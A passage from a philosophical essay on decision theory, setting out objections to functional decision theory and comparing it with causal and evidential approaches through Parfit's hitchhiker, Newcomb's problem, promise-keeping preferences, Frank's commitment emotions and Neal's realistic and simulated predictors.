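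The main technical objection to FDT is to the step where the agent supposes that *F*(*x*) is different. *F* is a fixed function, so if its response to reaching town is to pay, that response could no more have been different than 6288 + 1048 could have been something other than 7336. To evaluate refusing, the traveller has to work out what else would be true if something impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and call it the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula takes a graph of the relevant dependencies as given. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has shown how to learn causal graphs from observation and experiment, but FDT has no comparable method for learning the graphs it needs.

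One of the three difficulties Schwarz raises comes from proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if FDT actually recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would imply that box B is empty, that it contains a million and that it contains a round square.

Supposing the false output also creates a problem for the agent's probabilities. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which may imply that the output is impossible. She would then be certain of some premises but reject what follows from them, so her degrees of belief would violate the ordinary laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility from simpler principles of preference, also applies to FDT, but Schwarz points out that the theorem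 assumes probabilities that obey these laws.

His remaining worry is whether FDT would still have the same outputs for other problems if its output for one problem were different. If not, an agent might have to choose an act now because of the advantages of a different act in some unrelated problem.

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion by trying to imagine the nearest world in which the sum has a different answer. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he ends up imagining a world without atoms or electrons, which doesn't help the agent decide how many boxes to take. Until someone supplies an account of these suppositions, he considers FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

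Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her procedure had a different output. People often answer such questions well in ordinary life.

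The comparison with mathematicians is only partly helpful. Mathematicians can consider both possibilities because they don't know which is true. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an FDT agent to be almost certain what her procedure recommends, yet she must still be able to evaluate the alternative. Their appeal to everyday reasoning is stronger, because most people can easily think "if I were the sort of person who refused, he would have left me", but that thought doesn't require anything mathematically impossible.

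Schwarz suggests building the theory on suppositions of this kind. The agent would suppose that she is someone who would choose *a* in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility even if it is false. In Parfit's hitchhiker, this gives the same result as updateless CDT, because a traveller with a different disposition would have had a different face. The proposal is harder to extend to copies, because supposing that the agent has a different disposition doesn't obviously change anyone else's.

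### Which processes run the same procedure?

Even if the suppositions made sense, an FDT agent would have to know which things in the world depend on her procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same in both places, but the same function in different notation if it means the opposite there. Physically, there are only the two machines, and he thinks that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret them.

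MacAskill also points out that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box and English people two, a predictor could beat chance by asking where the agent came from. Under FDT, this would apparently count as a mere correlation, so the agent would take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. He adds that cases range continuously from a lesion to a predictor, and that FDT's advice must change suddenly somewhere along that range.

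Demski accepts that FDT agents may take two boxes against a very crude predictor and doesn't consider this a mistake. The sudden change doesn't bother him, because any theory that maximises expected value will switch its advice when a tiny change makes one option better than another. He is more troubled by the calculators, and calls the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals "a grave difficulty". But he thinks other theories will face it too, since a program that follows CDT or EDT may be able to prove what it is going to do.

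Parfit's hitchhiker is an easier case for FDT than MacAskill's examples. The driver doesn't have to model the traveller's reasoning, because the traveller does that herself. In the desert she thinks about what she would do in town, and the driver reads the answer in her face. Her decision procedure therefore runs once when she anticipates the choice and again when she makes it, and his judgement depends on the first run. If he went by her accent or her shoes instead, his judgement wouldn't depend on her decision procedure, and FDT would give her no reason to pay.

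Demski also observes that many of these problems can be written as one-player game trees. Updateless choice then means picking the strategy with the highest expected value at the start, even if some of its later moves don't look best when the player reaches them. This involves no impossible suppositions, because the tree already specifies how each strategy affects what happens. The technical objection therefore damages FDT as a general theory much more than it damages the argument for paying the driver.

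### An attempt to define the operation

In March 2026, *Operationalizing FDT* tried to specify what an agent does when she supposes that her procedure has a different output. Its first example is Parfit's hitchhiker, with rescue worth 1,000 and a payment of 1. The traveller considers the node "does my algorithm pay?". Setting it to "yes" gives her 999, and setting it to "no" gives her 0.

With ordinary causation, an agent can't have observed the effects of an act she has yet to perform, but she may already know facts that depend logically on what her algorithm does. The traveller knows that she is in town, and her being there depends on whether her algorithm pays. The definition must therefore say what happens to this knowledge, as well as whether to cut the links between her algorithm and whatever influenced it.

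| | Keep observations that depend on her choice | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links from earlier influences | Refuses | Pays |
| Leave those links in place | Refuses (this is EDT) | Pays |

Only forgetting makes a difference in town. MacDermott and colleagues likewise found that logical dependence alone doesn't make her pay. The essay's preferred definition is to forget, cut the links and then assume that the node has the chosen value.

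Drawing the graph is harder. In the essay, the agent starts with an intuitive guess about which logical facts depend on which, then tests it as she would a causal graph. If *A* influences *C* only through *B*, for example, then someone who already knows *B* should learn nothing about *C* from *A*. The agent revises her graph until it fits all such patterns in her beliefs.

This test fails if she already knows the facts, because the patterns appear only when she is uncertain about them. The essay proposes either returning to an earlier state of her beliefs or measuring how much the shortest arguments for two facts have in common. A commenter objects that shared arguments can reveal only positive connections, since a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. The test may also fit several graphs whose arrows point in different directions, though the essay argues that richer graphs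 will usually settle the direction. The direction is crucial for the traveller because if her algorithm's output depended on the driver's judgement, and not the reverse, changing that output would have no effect on him.

The essay concedes that a proper definition would not begin with intuition. An agent who follows its version of FDT keeps the $100 in a variant of the counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. Her choice doesn't affect the digit, so the definition gives her no reason to forget it. To pay, she would need a separate rule for setting aside mathematical knowledge. So the proposal clarifies the operation for the hitchhiker but doesn't yet supply the general method critics ask for.

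### A father who followed the same theory

Schwarz has another objection that would remain even if someone solved the technical problem. In his example, a woman is deciding whether to have children. She is sure they would make her miserable, but she would much rather live miserably than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to her, a miserable life with children 6 and a happy life without them 10. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her father would not have had her if FDT had recommended against children. Her expected value is 6 if FDT recommends having children and 0.5 × 10 = 5 if it recommends against. Under FDT she therefore has children and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father would remain childless and happy. Schwarz argues that FDT makes her consider what would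 follow if everyone who uses the theory chose differently, and not only the consequences of her own disposition.

A defender of FDT can reply that the comparison is unfair, because the CDT agent benefits from having a father who followed FDT. If both generations followed CDT, the father would have had no children and his daughter would not exist, whereas she would exist and get 6 if both followed FDT. An FDT agent whose father followed CDT would have no reason to connect her choice with his, so she too could remain childless and happy.

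This reply shows that families do better if they all follow FDT, but Schwarz asked what one woman should do, given the father she had. Her father made his choice before she was born and was not predicting hers, while the driver was responding to the traveller herself. An updateless causal agent can act on this difference. If she had been a different kind of person, the driver would have judged her differently, but her father would have made the same decision, so she pays the driver and disregards her father's decision. However, she does worse than an FDT agent when the two prisoners are exact copies of each other. She and her copy would both confess and serve five years, while two FDT agents would stay silent and serve one.

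## Changing what the agent values instead of how it decides

Many people in the traveller's position would pay because they dislike breaking promises. If that dislike is strong enough, they should pay under both CDT and EDT, and the problem gives them no reason to look for a new theory of choice. This solution keeps the rule for choosing and changes the utility function. It works only for travellers who care enough about keeping their word.

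### How strong the dislike must be

Let *d* be the utility the traveller loses by breaking her promise. Refusing in town is now worth 1,000,000 − *d*, while paying is still worth 999,000, so she pays if *d* is more than 1,000. This threshold is only a thousandth of what she gains by being rescued. A driver who is right 99% of the time gives her an expected utility of 989,010, the same as an FDT agent. Her dislike of breaking the promise lowers her utility only by the fare, because she never breaks it.

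The size of her dislike, *d*, still matters. If *d* is 2,000 and the driver wants 5,000, she would keep the money, and he will probably foresee this and leave her. An FDT agent with no such dislike would pay any price up to about 989,900. The economist Miettinen describes a preference for not lying as a partial commitment device, which makes some informal agreements possible. He finds that in symmetric games where one party's effort makes the other's less worthwhile, this preference tends to commit people less strongly as agreements become more efficient.

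What exactly she dislikes also matters. Suppose a pharmacist in town offers her a free pill that removes all guilt. If she only wants to avoid feeling guilty, she should take the pill and keep the money, and a driver who foresees that will not drive her to town. If she objects to breaking her word, whether or not it makes her feel bad, the pill does not remove her reason to pay.

### Willing, torn and unwilling travellers

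The same reasoning can be put in general terms. Let abandonment be worth 0, rescue with payment *b*, and rescue without payment *a*. The driver rescues travellers who would pay with probability *r* and travellers who would refuse with probability *s*. Since abandonment adds nothing, a policy of paying is worth *r* × *b* and a policy of refusing is worth *s* × *a*. Paying is the better policy when

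*r* × *b* > *s* × *a*

When *a* > 0, this is equivalent to *b*/*a* > *s*/*r*. The left side is the share of the rescue's value that remains after she pays, and the right side is a refuser's chance of rescue divided by a payer's. In the standard case, the left side is 0.999, far more than the right side, which is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101.

In town, she only has to compare *b* with *a*. If we ignore ties and assume that *a* is above 0 and that the driver is at least as likely to take payers as refusers, there are three kinds of traveller.

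| Traveller | Her values | Better act in town | Better policy beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | *b* > *a* | Pay | Pay |
| Torn | *b* < *a*, but *r* × *b* > *s* × *a* | Refuse | Pay |
| Unwilling | *b* < *a* and *r* × *b* < *s* × *a* | Refuse | Refuse |

The traveller with the standard utilities is torn. If breaking her promise would lower her utility by 5,000, *a* would fall to 995,000 while *b* stayed at 999,000, and she would be willing.

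As an example of someone unwilling, suppose the driver is a poor judge who rescues 60% of payers and 40% of refusers. Rescue is worth 100 to the hitchhiker if she keeps her money and 50 if she pays. A policy of paying is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, so she should refuse both in town and beforehand. If the driver were right 99% of the time, paying would be worth 49.5 and refusing 1. The same values would then make her torn, because paying would be better beforehand and refusing would be better in town. Paying becomes the better policy when the driver's accuracy exceeds two thirds.

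Some travellers are unwilling to pay however accurate the driver is. Suppose a traveller has left her savings to famine relief in her will, and cares more about what $1,000 would do there than about her own life. The charity gets the $1,000 if the driver abandons her, but not if she pays him. For her, *b* is below 0, so paying can't be the better policy.

### Succeeding whatever the agent values

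To succeed across utility functions in this case, a theory must lead any agent who follows it to the policy with the higher expected utility by her own utility function, whatever the values of *a*, *b*, *r* and *s*. She must pay if she is willing or torn, and refuse if she is unwilling.

| How she decides | Willing | Torn | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT, with no way to bind herself | Pays | Refuses (the worse policy) | Refuses |
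| "Always pay" | Pays | Pays | Pays (the worse policy) |
| CDT, with a free way to bind herself before the driver reads her | Pays | Binds herself and pays | Stays free and refuses |
| Resolute choice | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| FDT, updateless CDT or updateless EDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

Gauthier's revised test also passes, as long as the traveller is careful about what she promises. In the example with the poor judge, giving an assurance is worth 30 to her and staying silent is worth 40, so she stays silent. If she had given an assurance anyway and reached town, the test would require her to keep it, because paying leaves her with 50, more than the 40 she could have expected had she stayed silent.

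A dislike of breaking promises can have the same effect for a CDT agent. Suppose her dislike is always larger than *a* − *b*. If she is torn, she makes the promise, knowing that she will keep it; if she is unwilling, she doesn't make it and remains free to refuse. The promise works like the instruction to the bank, except that she can make it anywhere.

Gratitude is less flexible, since she can't decide beforehand whether to feel it. If the unwilling traveller would lose 60 by not repaying a rescuer, the value of refusing in town falls from 100 to 40, and she pays the 50. Her policy is now worth 30, whereas without gratitude she would refuse, and that policy would be worth 40. But judged by her new values, she is right to pay, because refusing would be worth only 0.4 × 40 = 16. Whether gratitude has helped her therefore depends on whether we judge by the values she has or the ones she would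 have had without it.

CDT still does not succeed across utility functions, because an agent may not care about keeping promises, and a traveller who does not care can still expect only 10,000. But the failure is narrower than it first appears. Whatever else she values, a CDT agent will do well if she hates breaking promises enough and can make one before the driver reads her.

### Barta's filter and the appeal to honour

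In 2010, contributors to LessWrong argued over whether hitchhikers who pay are following an unusual rule or satisfying an ordinary desire. In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, Barta lowers the price to $0.01, rules out communication and replaces the driver with Omega, a being that predicts perfectly. Omega rescues only people who would pay afterwards, so every survivor pays, including those who can see that paying will do them no good. Barta calls such a situation a "Parfitian filter", because only certain kinds of minds get through it.

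Barta compares two explanations of why a survivor pays. The survivor may value Omega's having the cent more than keeping it herself, or she may care only about herself but decide by a rule that gets her through the filter. Barta says both fit what we observe and prefers the second, because the first adds a questionable assumption about the survivor's values. Barta doesn't count the limit on the survivor's decision rule as an extra assumption, since both explanations need it.

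Barta applies the same reasoning to parents, with natural selection in Omega's place. Parents who didn't care enough for their children left fewer descendants, so parents alive today act as though caring for a child were a condition of having been born. Following Drescher, Barta holds that an act can be a means to a goal without causing it, and suggests that moral intuitions are how people recognise such means.

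This is supposed to explain some experiments reviewed by the psychologist Joshua Greene (not the Greene who wrote *Rationality and Success*). Participants still judged an act wrong after the experimenters had removed every consequence they appealed to, and could say only that they knew it was wrong. Joshua Greene took this as a sign of bad reasoning. Barta replies that the best choice sometimes causes no future benefit, so being unable to name one doesn't prove a mistake.

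A commenter called Perplexed answered that evolution had more likely changed what people want and left them with a roughly standard way of deciding. On this account, the traveller promises to pay, and the driver judges from her body language that she is probably sincere. She then pays because breaking the promise would be worse for her than losing the money. Parents simply want their children to do well. Friends who refuse to betray each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma hate being informers, so their utilities differ from those in the textbook. Perplexed concluded that human moral behaviour requires no new decision theory, though AI systems might.

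Barta's appeal to simplicity is weaker than it looks, because "a rule that gets through the filter" could be any of several rules. FDT and "always pay" both get through, and so does an agent who follows CDT and has the right desires, which is Perplexed's explanation. The filter selects people by what they do, so we can't tell from it whether their values or their rule makes them do it. A dislike of breaking promises would also explain why people keep promises elsewhere, so it isn't invented for this case, as a special fondness for Omega would be.

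Barta's version creates one difficulty for Perplexed. If the traveller can't communicate with Omega, she has made no promise, so Perplexed must appeal to something else, such as gratitude. But the price is only a cent, so almost any gratitude would be enough. Barta set the price low so that readers would feel inclined to pay, but the low price also makes the case poor evidence for either explanation.

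The comparison with parents is harder to defend. Like the woman in Schwarz's example whose father followed FDT, a parent would exist whether or not she now looked after a child, because natural selection acted on her ancestors. It is more plausible that parents look after their children because they love them.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank had already proposed how useful desires could develop. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank 1987) models people's tastes as depending on how well those tastes solve commitment problems, in which people must bind themselves to acts that will later look unattractive. For example, a blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but someone known to blush has a great advantage when others need to trust her.

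Parfit's traveller also blushes, but her face reveals that she won't pay, so she is left stranded. She needs a conscience as well, and it won't help her unless others can detect it. If the driver takes half of all travellers without being able to tell them apart, *r* and *s* are both 0.5. In the standard utilities, travellers who would pay can then expect 499,500, slightly less than the 500,000 that those who would refuse can expect.

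Frank developed the theory in his book *Passions Within Reason*. Ridley (1996), in *Virtue is a grace*, explains it with a story of Schelling's that closely resembles the hitchhiker. A kidnapper loses his nerve and would release his victim if she agreed not to testify against him. But once free, she would have no reason to keep her word, so he can't safely let her go. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime, so that each could inform on the other. Few victims have such a crime to confess, but most people have emotions that others can recognise. Two friends who open a restaurant, one cooking and the other keeping the books, could easily cheat each other, but they can go ahead because each expects guilt to make cheating painful for the other.

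Anger can make threats credible in the same way. In another of Frank's examples, a neighbour lets his cattle stray into a farmer's wheat, and a lawsuit would cost more than the damage. The neighbour knows that a calculating farmer would not sue, but a farmer with a temper might, so the neighbour is more likely to keep his cattle in if the farmer has a temper. Changing what someone values has a different result here from Gauthier's revised test, under which an agent should drop a threat that has failed. In Gauthier's story about the lane, a farmer for whom revenge was worth more than 6 would let the lane fall into ruin, and would be right to do so under CDT. Valuing revenge this much is dangerous. Frank's book opens with members of the Hatfield family massacring some of the McCoys, an act of revenge that brought further revenge on the killers.

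A reviewer of the book in The New York Review of Books found an apparent paradox in the idea that impulsive, emotional people generally do better for themselves than calculating, selfish ones. The idea seems less paradoxical once we distinguish the disposition from the acts it leads to. Ridley reports a cynic's suggestion that honesty is only an investment in a good reputation. Frank can answer that some honest or generous acts bring no return at all, such as tipping in a restaurant one will never revisit. The diner tips because she has feelings that benefit her on other occasions. The traveller likewise gains nothing by paying, but the honesty that leads her to pay has already saved her life.

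It isn't clear whether the emotions Frank describes change people's values or restrict how they act on them. Ridley says that they alter the rewards, in which case guilt belongs in the utility function and the traveller should pay under CDT. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, describes guilt as a constraint on what a dispassionate calculation would favour. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank must be understood as endorsing a version of Gauthier's constrained maximisation, which it considers discredited. That criticism doesn't affect Ridley's reading, on which the traveller simply maximises her utility, including guilt.

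Even on that reading, guilt is not always enough. Suppose each prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma would feel guilt equivalent to two years in prison if she betrayed a partner who had stayed silent. If her partner stays silent, she now prefers silence, because one year in prison is better than the equivalent of two. But if her partner confesses, she still prefers to confess and serve five years instead of eight. Each will therefore stay silent only if she is confident enough that the other will, and visible emotions could give them that confidence.

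Ridley also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's account of twelve patients who had lost their emotions after damage to part of the frontal lobe. They performed normally on psychological tests but couldn't keep jobs or make up their minds. This suggests that people need emotions to make decisions, but it is weaker evidence for Frank's claim that emotions make others trust the person who has them.

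### Which desires are useful

Schwarz uses the same idea to resist an evolutionary argument for FDT. Situations like blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma probably arose often in our evolutionary past, so evolution might seem to have favoured people who refuse blackmailers and cooperate with others like themselves. Schwarz answers that "tweaking" the utility function would have produced the same behaviour. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would make one that followed CDT and cared what happened to others.

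This works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each prisoner minds her partner's years in prison as much as her own. If her partner stays silent, silence costs two years in total and confessing costs eight. If her partner confesses, silence costs eight and confessing ten. Silence is better either way, and it would still be better if she cared only a little more than 60% as much about her partner as about herself. (In Schwarz's own version the longest sentence is ten years, so silence and confession come out equal if the partner confesses.)

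Caring about others is much less useful to the hitchhiker, because the payment only moves $1,000 from her to the driver. If she cares about his money exactly as much as her own, she is indifferent. To prefer paying, she has to care about his money more than her own, or believe that he needs it more than she does. The traveller who saves every spare dollar for famine relief refuses to pay because she cares a great deal about others. Schwarz's agent would need a more specific desire, such as a wish to keep promises or repay favours.

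Resisting blackmail takes a different and much stronger desire. Schwarz imagines a victim so proud that he would rather ruin himself along with the blackmailer than submit. If the secret would cost him 1,000,000 and the demand is for 1,000, he must value his pride at more than 999,000. An agent known to be this vengeful would rarely receive a demand. If he did receive one, he would refuse and lose as much as an FDT agent, although he would get what he most wanted.

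Schwarz admits that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if the boxes were transparent, but he thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours. A theorist could give the agent a dislike of box A worth more than 1,000, though inventing desires for each new problem starts to look like redescribing the outcomes to save the theory. Schwarz also grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives in a world like ours if they followed FDT. Such agents are often torn, in the sense used above, and changing what agents value does not help those who stay selfish.

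### Could behaviour tell the explanations apart?

A single payment in the standard case can't show whether a traveller is keeping her word or following an updateless rule. Changing the case can distinguish between particular versions of these explanations. The table compares a CDT agent who assigns a penalty of 2,000 to breaking a promise with a selfish agent who follows an updateless rule. Both agents know the details of each case.

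| Case | CDT with the dislike | Updateless, without it |
|---|---|---|
| She promised 1,000 and the driver read her accurately | Pays | Pays |
| She promised 5,000 and the driver read her accurately | Keeps the money | Pays |
| She made no promise, but the driver read her accurately | Keeps the money | Pays |
| She promised 1,000, but the driver decided by tossing a coin | Pays | Keeps the money |
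| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |

In the coin-toss case, the traveller's willingness to pay did nothing to get her rescued, so a selfish updateless agent has no reason to pay, even though she gave her word. Anyone who thinks she still owes the driver must have a reason other than the benefits of having a good policy. Tipping in an unfamiliar restaurant is an everyday parallel, if the waiter couldn't have predicted the tip. How reliably people keep promises when they gain nothing by it is a question for experiments.

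Such evidence could count against FDT as a description of how someone decides, or against a dislike of a fixed size, but it couldn't rule out every rule or every desire. A crude inherited rule, "repay whoever helps you", would lead someone to pay the driver who tossed a coin, just as gratitude would. A dislike of breaking promises might also grow with the amount at stake, so that the hitchhiker would pay 5,000 too. Barta acknowledges that several utility functions can explain the same actions equally well.

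The explanations may still predict different reactions if the traveller can't pay. Suppose every cash machine in town breaks down and she has no other way to pay before the driver leaves for good. A selfish traveller who was going to pay only because of her rule should be pleased to have 1,000 more than she expected, while one who cares about keeping her word might well be sorry.

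## What the description of the case leaves out

If the driver tosses a coin instead of studying the traveller, a selfish traveller has no reason to pay him, whichever of these theories she follows. Since the 1970s, critics have argued that the standard description of Newcomb's problem leaves out details of this kind, and that the problem has no single right answer without them. The same criticism applies to Parfit's hitchhiker, though some of the missing details differ.

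### Accurate about whom?

A predictor can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong about every one-boxer. If 990 out of every 1,000 people take both boxes, she can do this by predicting that everyone will. An agent who faces her gets nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both, so EDT agrees with CDT that the agent should take both.

In *Newcomb's Many Problems*, Levi (1975) read the story as specifying only the predictor's overall success rate, and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that it is more natural to require the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, because that measures the predictor's skill whatever mix of people she meets. He also quotes Stalnaker's first reaction, that a predictor could easily be right 90% of the time, since almost everyone would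 take both boxes.

The ambiguity in "99% accurate" can reverse the verdict on whether the hitchhiker should pay. If 99% of travellers would pay, a driver who predicts that everyone will pay, and so rescues everyone, is right about 99% of them. Refusing to pay is then worth 1,000,000 and paying is worth 999,000, so even an FDT agent who knows that the driver rescues everyone will refuse. The usual calculation avoids this result by assuming that the driver is 99% accurate about both payers and refusers.

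Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, held more broadly that "no conceivable kind of situation" has all the features that readers naturally take the story to have. He also called the question of what to do "idle" if the agent's existing character determines her choice, though he softened this for cases where it does not do so rigidly. José Luis Bermúdez doubts that Mackie ruled out every possibility, but in 2018 he challenged anyone who thinks the problem matters to describe a complete case and explain how a rational agent could come to have the probabilities it requires.

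Maitzen and Wilson argue that the description of Newcomb's problem leaves out what the agent believes. If she doesn't think the contents of box B depend on a prediction of her choice, she should obviously take both boxes. If she does think so, they argue, any attempt to specify her circumstances leads to a vicious regress, because it has to include a prediction of what she will choose in those same circumstances. Parfit's hitchhiker seems less vulnerable to this objection, because the driver can consider whether he will get his $1,000 without first describing everything the traveller believes about his prediction.

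The physicists David Wolpert and Gregory Benford claim, in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), that Newcomb's problem merges two games. In one, the prediction matches the choice with a fixed probability, so a one-boxer has a 99% chance of the million and a two-boxer has a 1% chance. In the other, the prediction is statistically independent of the choice, so both have the same chance of the million and the two-boxer gets an extra $1,000. Neal replies that the second game drops the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. Causal theorists don't need the second game to justify taking both boxes, since Lewis's formula recommends it even if the choice and the prediction are correlated.

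### An ordinary predictor

Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge. EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so she doesn't need extraordinary powers. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if she were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one. He describes how someone with plenty of money and few scruples could set up the problem:

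1. The predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts about them, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four facts give 16 categories.
2. She tells a sample of people from each category that they face a predictor with, say, 70% accuracy. She fakes the evidence for this and records what they choose.
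3. She works out how accurately she could predict people from these records. If she can't reach 70%, she tries again with new people and a lower figure, until the accuracy she claims is one she can achieve.
4. She then runs the experiment with real predictions, and what she tells the participants about her accuracy is now true.

The predictor sometimes has to randomise her predictions to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. If she predicts the more common choice in each category, she is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. If she instead predicts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, she is right about 77% of each group.

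These percentages are invented, and Neal has not run the experiment. The 70% accuracy in most of his calculations is also an assumption. The one empirical figure he cites comes from a 1992 study by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They asked 40 people several dozen questions about situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, then gave them a Newcomb problem and told them that a program developed at MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. No such program existed, and 65% of the participants took one box. Looking back at the data, Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers.

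Neal thinks this probably overstates how well the rule would work on new people, because the rule was chosen using the same 40 people's answers. The stakes were also only about a dollar. But he only needs accuracy somewhat above 50.05%, and it would be surprising if no ordinary facts about people were informative enough to achieve that.

Each participant must also think the accuracy figure applies to her, which is a harder requirement to meet. Neal discusses a story by Viger and colleagues in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no evidence about the box, so EDT also recommends taking both.

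The predictor's overall accuracy applies exactly to a participant who doesn't know her category and has no other relevant information. Someone who knows she has an unusual trait may have reason to trust the prediction less. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, but a participant with a trait shared by only 20% of people should think the prediction of her own choice is about 56% likely to be right. EDT would still recommend taking one box. Neal concedes that real people know so much about themselves that it would be hard in practice to guarantee they had the right beliefs, but he thinks it is enough that we can imagine a case without magic.

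### The same prediction for everyone

To show that participants should take both boxes, Neal introduces an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes one prediction for the whole population. She fills box B for everyone if most people would take one box, and leaves it empty for everyone if most would take both.

Suppose that a participant knows that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, thinks both equally likely, and considers herself typical. If she takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

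(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If she takes both boxes, the probability that she gets the million becomes 0.2. Under EDT, taking one box is therefore worth 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000 and taking both is worth 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 201,000, so she takes one.

Everyone in the population finds the same thing in box B, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, even though two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich. One-boxers therefore can't argue against two-boxing by asking two-boxers why they aren't rich.

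Evidentialists can reply that Neal has removed the feature that makes one-boxing attractive. When the predictor distinguishes between individuals, most one-boxers leave richer than most two-boxers. So Neal also needs an argument that covers individual predictions.

One version of Newcomb's problem is set in a town whose people descend from Norwegian and Italian settlers. The two groups differ in religion, diet, family ties and the books they have read, and any of these might affect how they approach the problem. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because she has seen church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant who takes both boxes should expect box B to be empty, because whatever led her to that choice probably also led people like her to choose the same way in the past.

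Neal thinks that if she knew exactly which influences connected her choice to the prediction, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the influences are, it is also true when she doesn't know them. He suspects that people take one box because they can't picture such a complicated set of causes, but can easily picture a single lesion that causes both smoking and cancer.

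Ahmed rejects this kind of argument because he thinks an agent faces a different problem once she has the missing information, when her choice is no longer evidence about the box. So what she should do with the information doesn't settle what she should do without it, unless we assume that evidence about things she can't affect is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute. Neal's town makes that assumption easier to accept but doesn't prove it. Neal's scenarios show that one-boxers and two-boxers can disagree about a case with nothing supernatural in it.

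His scenarios also create a dilemma for FDT. FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes when the predictor uses bowling scores, as it did in MacAskill's example of the Scots and the English. FDT agents would then be as poor as CDT agents, so FDT's supporters could not claim that it succeeds here where CDT fails. Alternatively, FDT agents might take one box because they treat earlier participants' choices as varying with their own, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

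### Prediction by simulation

Many people are most convinced that they should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal argues that the predictor can reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% only by simulating each participant's thoughts in detail. A choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. The predictor might be able to foresee such things from very detailed facts about someone's brain, but no earlier participant would have had the same brain, so statistics alone could not show her what those facts meant. She would have to know how brains work and simulate what this one would do.

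No existing technology comes close to simulating a person, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. Neal thinks a close simulation is probably possible in principle, though it would sometimes choose differently from the original. A program on a digital computer would be much easier to predict, since the predictor could run an exact copy in the same artificial surroundings, but Neal regards that as a different problem from the one about human beings.

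Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how a system works and not what it is made of. On this view, an accurate simulation of a participant is conscious. Someone deliberating in front of the boxes therefore can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. With equal credence in the two possibilities, and equal concern for the real participant in both, the advantage of taking one box under CDT is

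0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

Taking both boxes no longer dominates, because it is worse if she is the simulation, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. Neal concludes that the popular intuition about near-perfect predictors is not evidence against CDT.

The recommendation can depend on details as small as the number of simulations the predictor runs. If it runs three and predicts the majority result, participants do best by randomising, with about a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking both boxes. This earns them eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

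Near-perfect prediction may not always require a conscious simulation. For example, a philosopher who has defended one-boxing in print for thirty years is easy to predict. But she knows this, so she can be almost certain before she chooses that box B is full. By Neal's standard she no longer faces Newcomb's problem. One might also object that an agent who could be a simulation doesn't face it either, because she isn't sure that the predictor has already filled the box. Neal accepts that one can read the rules this way, and thinks this reading makes Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor impossible.

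### A simulated hitchhiker

We can apply the same reasoning to Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the driver runs a conscious simulation of the traveller at the cash machine and rescues the real traveller if the simulated one pays. Suppose also, for illustration, that a traveller who seems to be at a cash machine thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Either way, she cares about what happens to the real traveller and expects the other version of herself to pay.

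| | If she is real (50%) | If she is simulated (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 999,000 | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Refuse | 1,000,000 | 0 | 500,000 |

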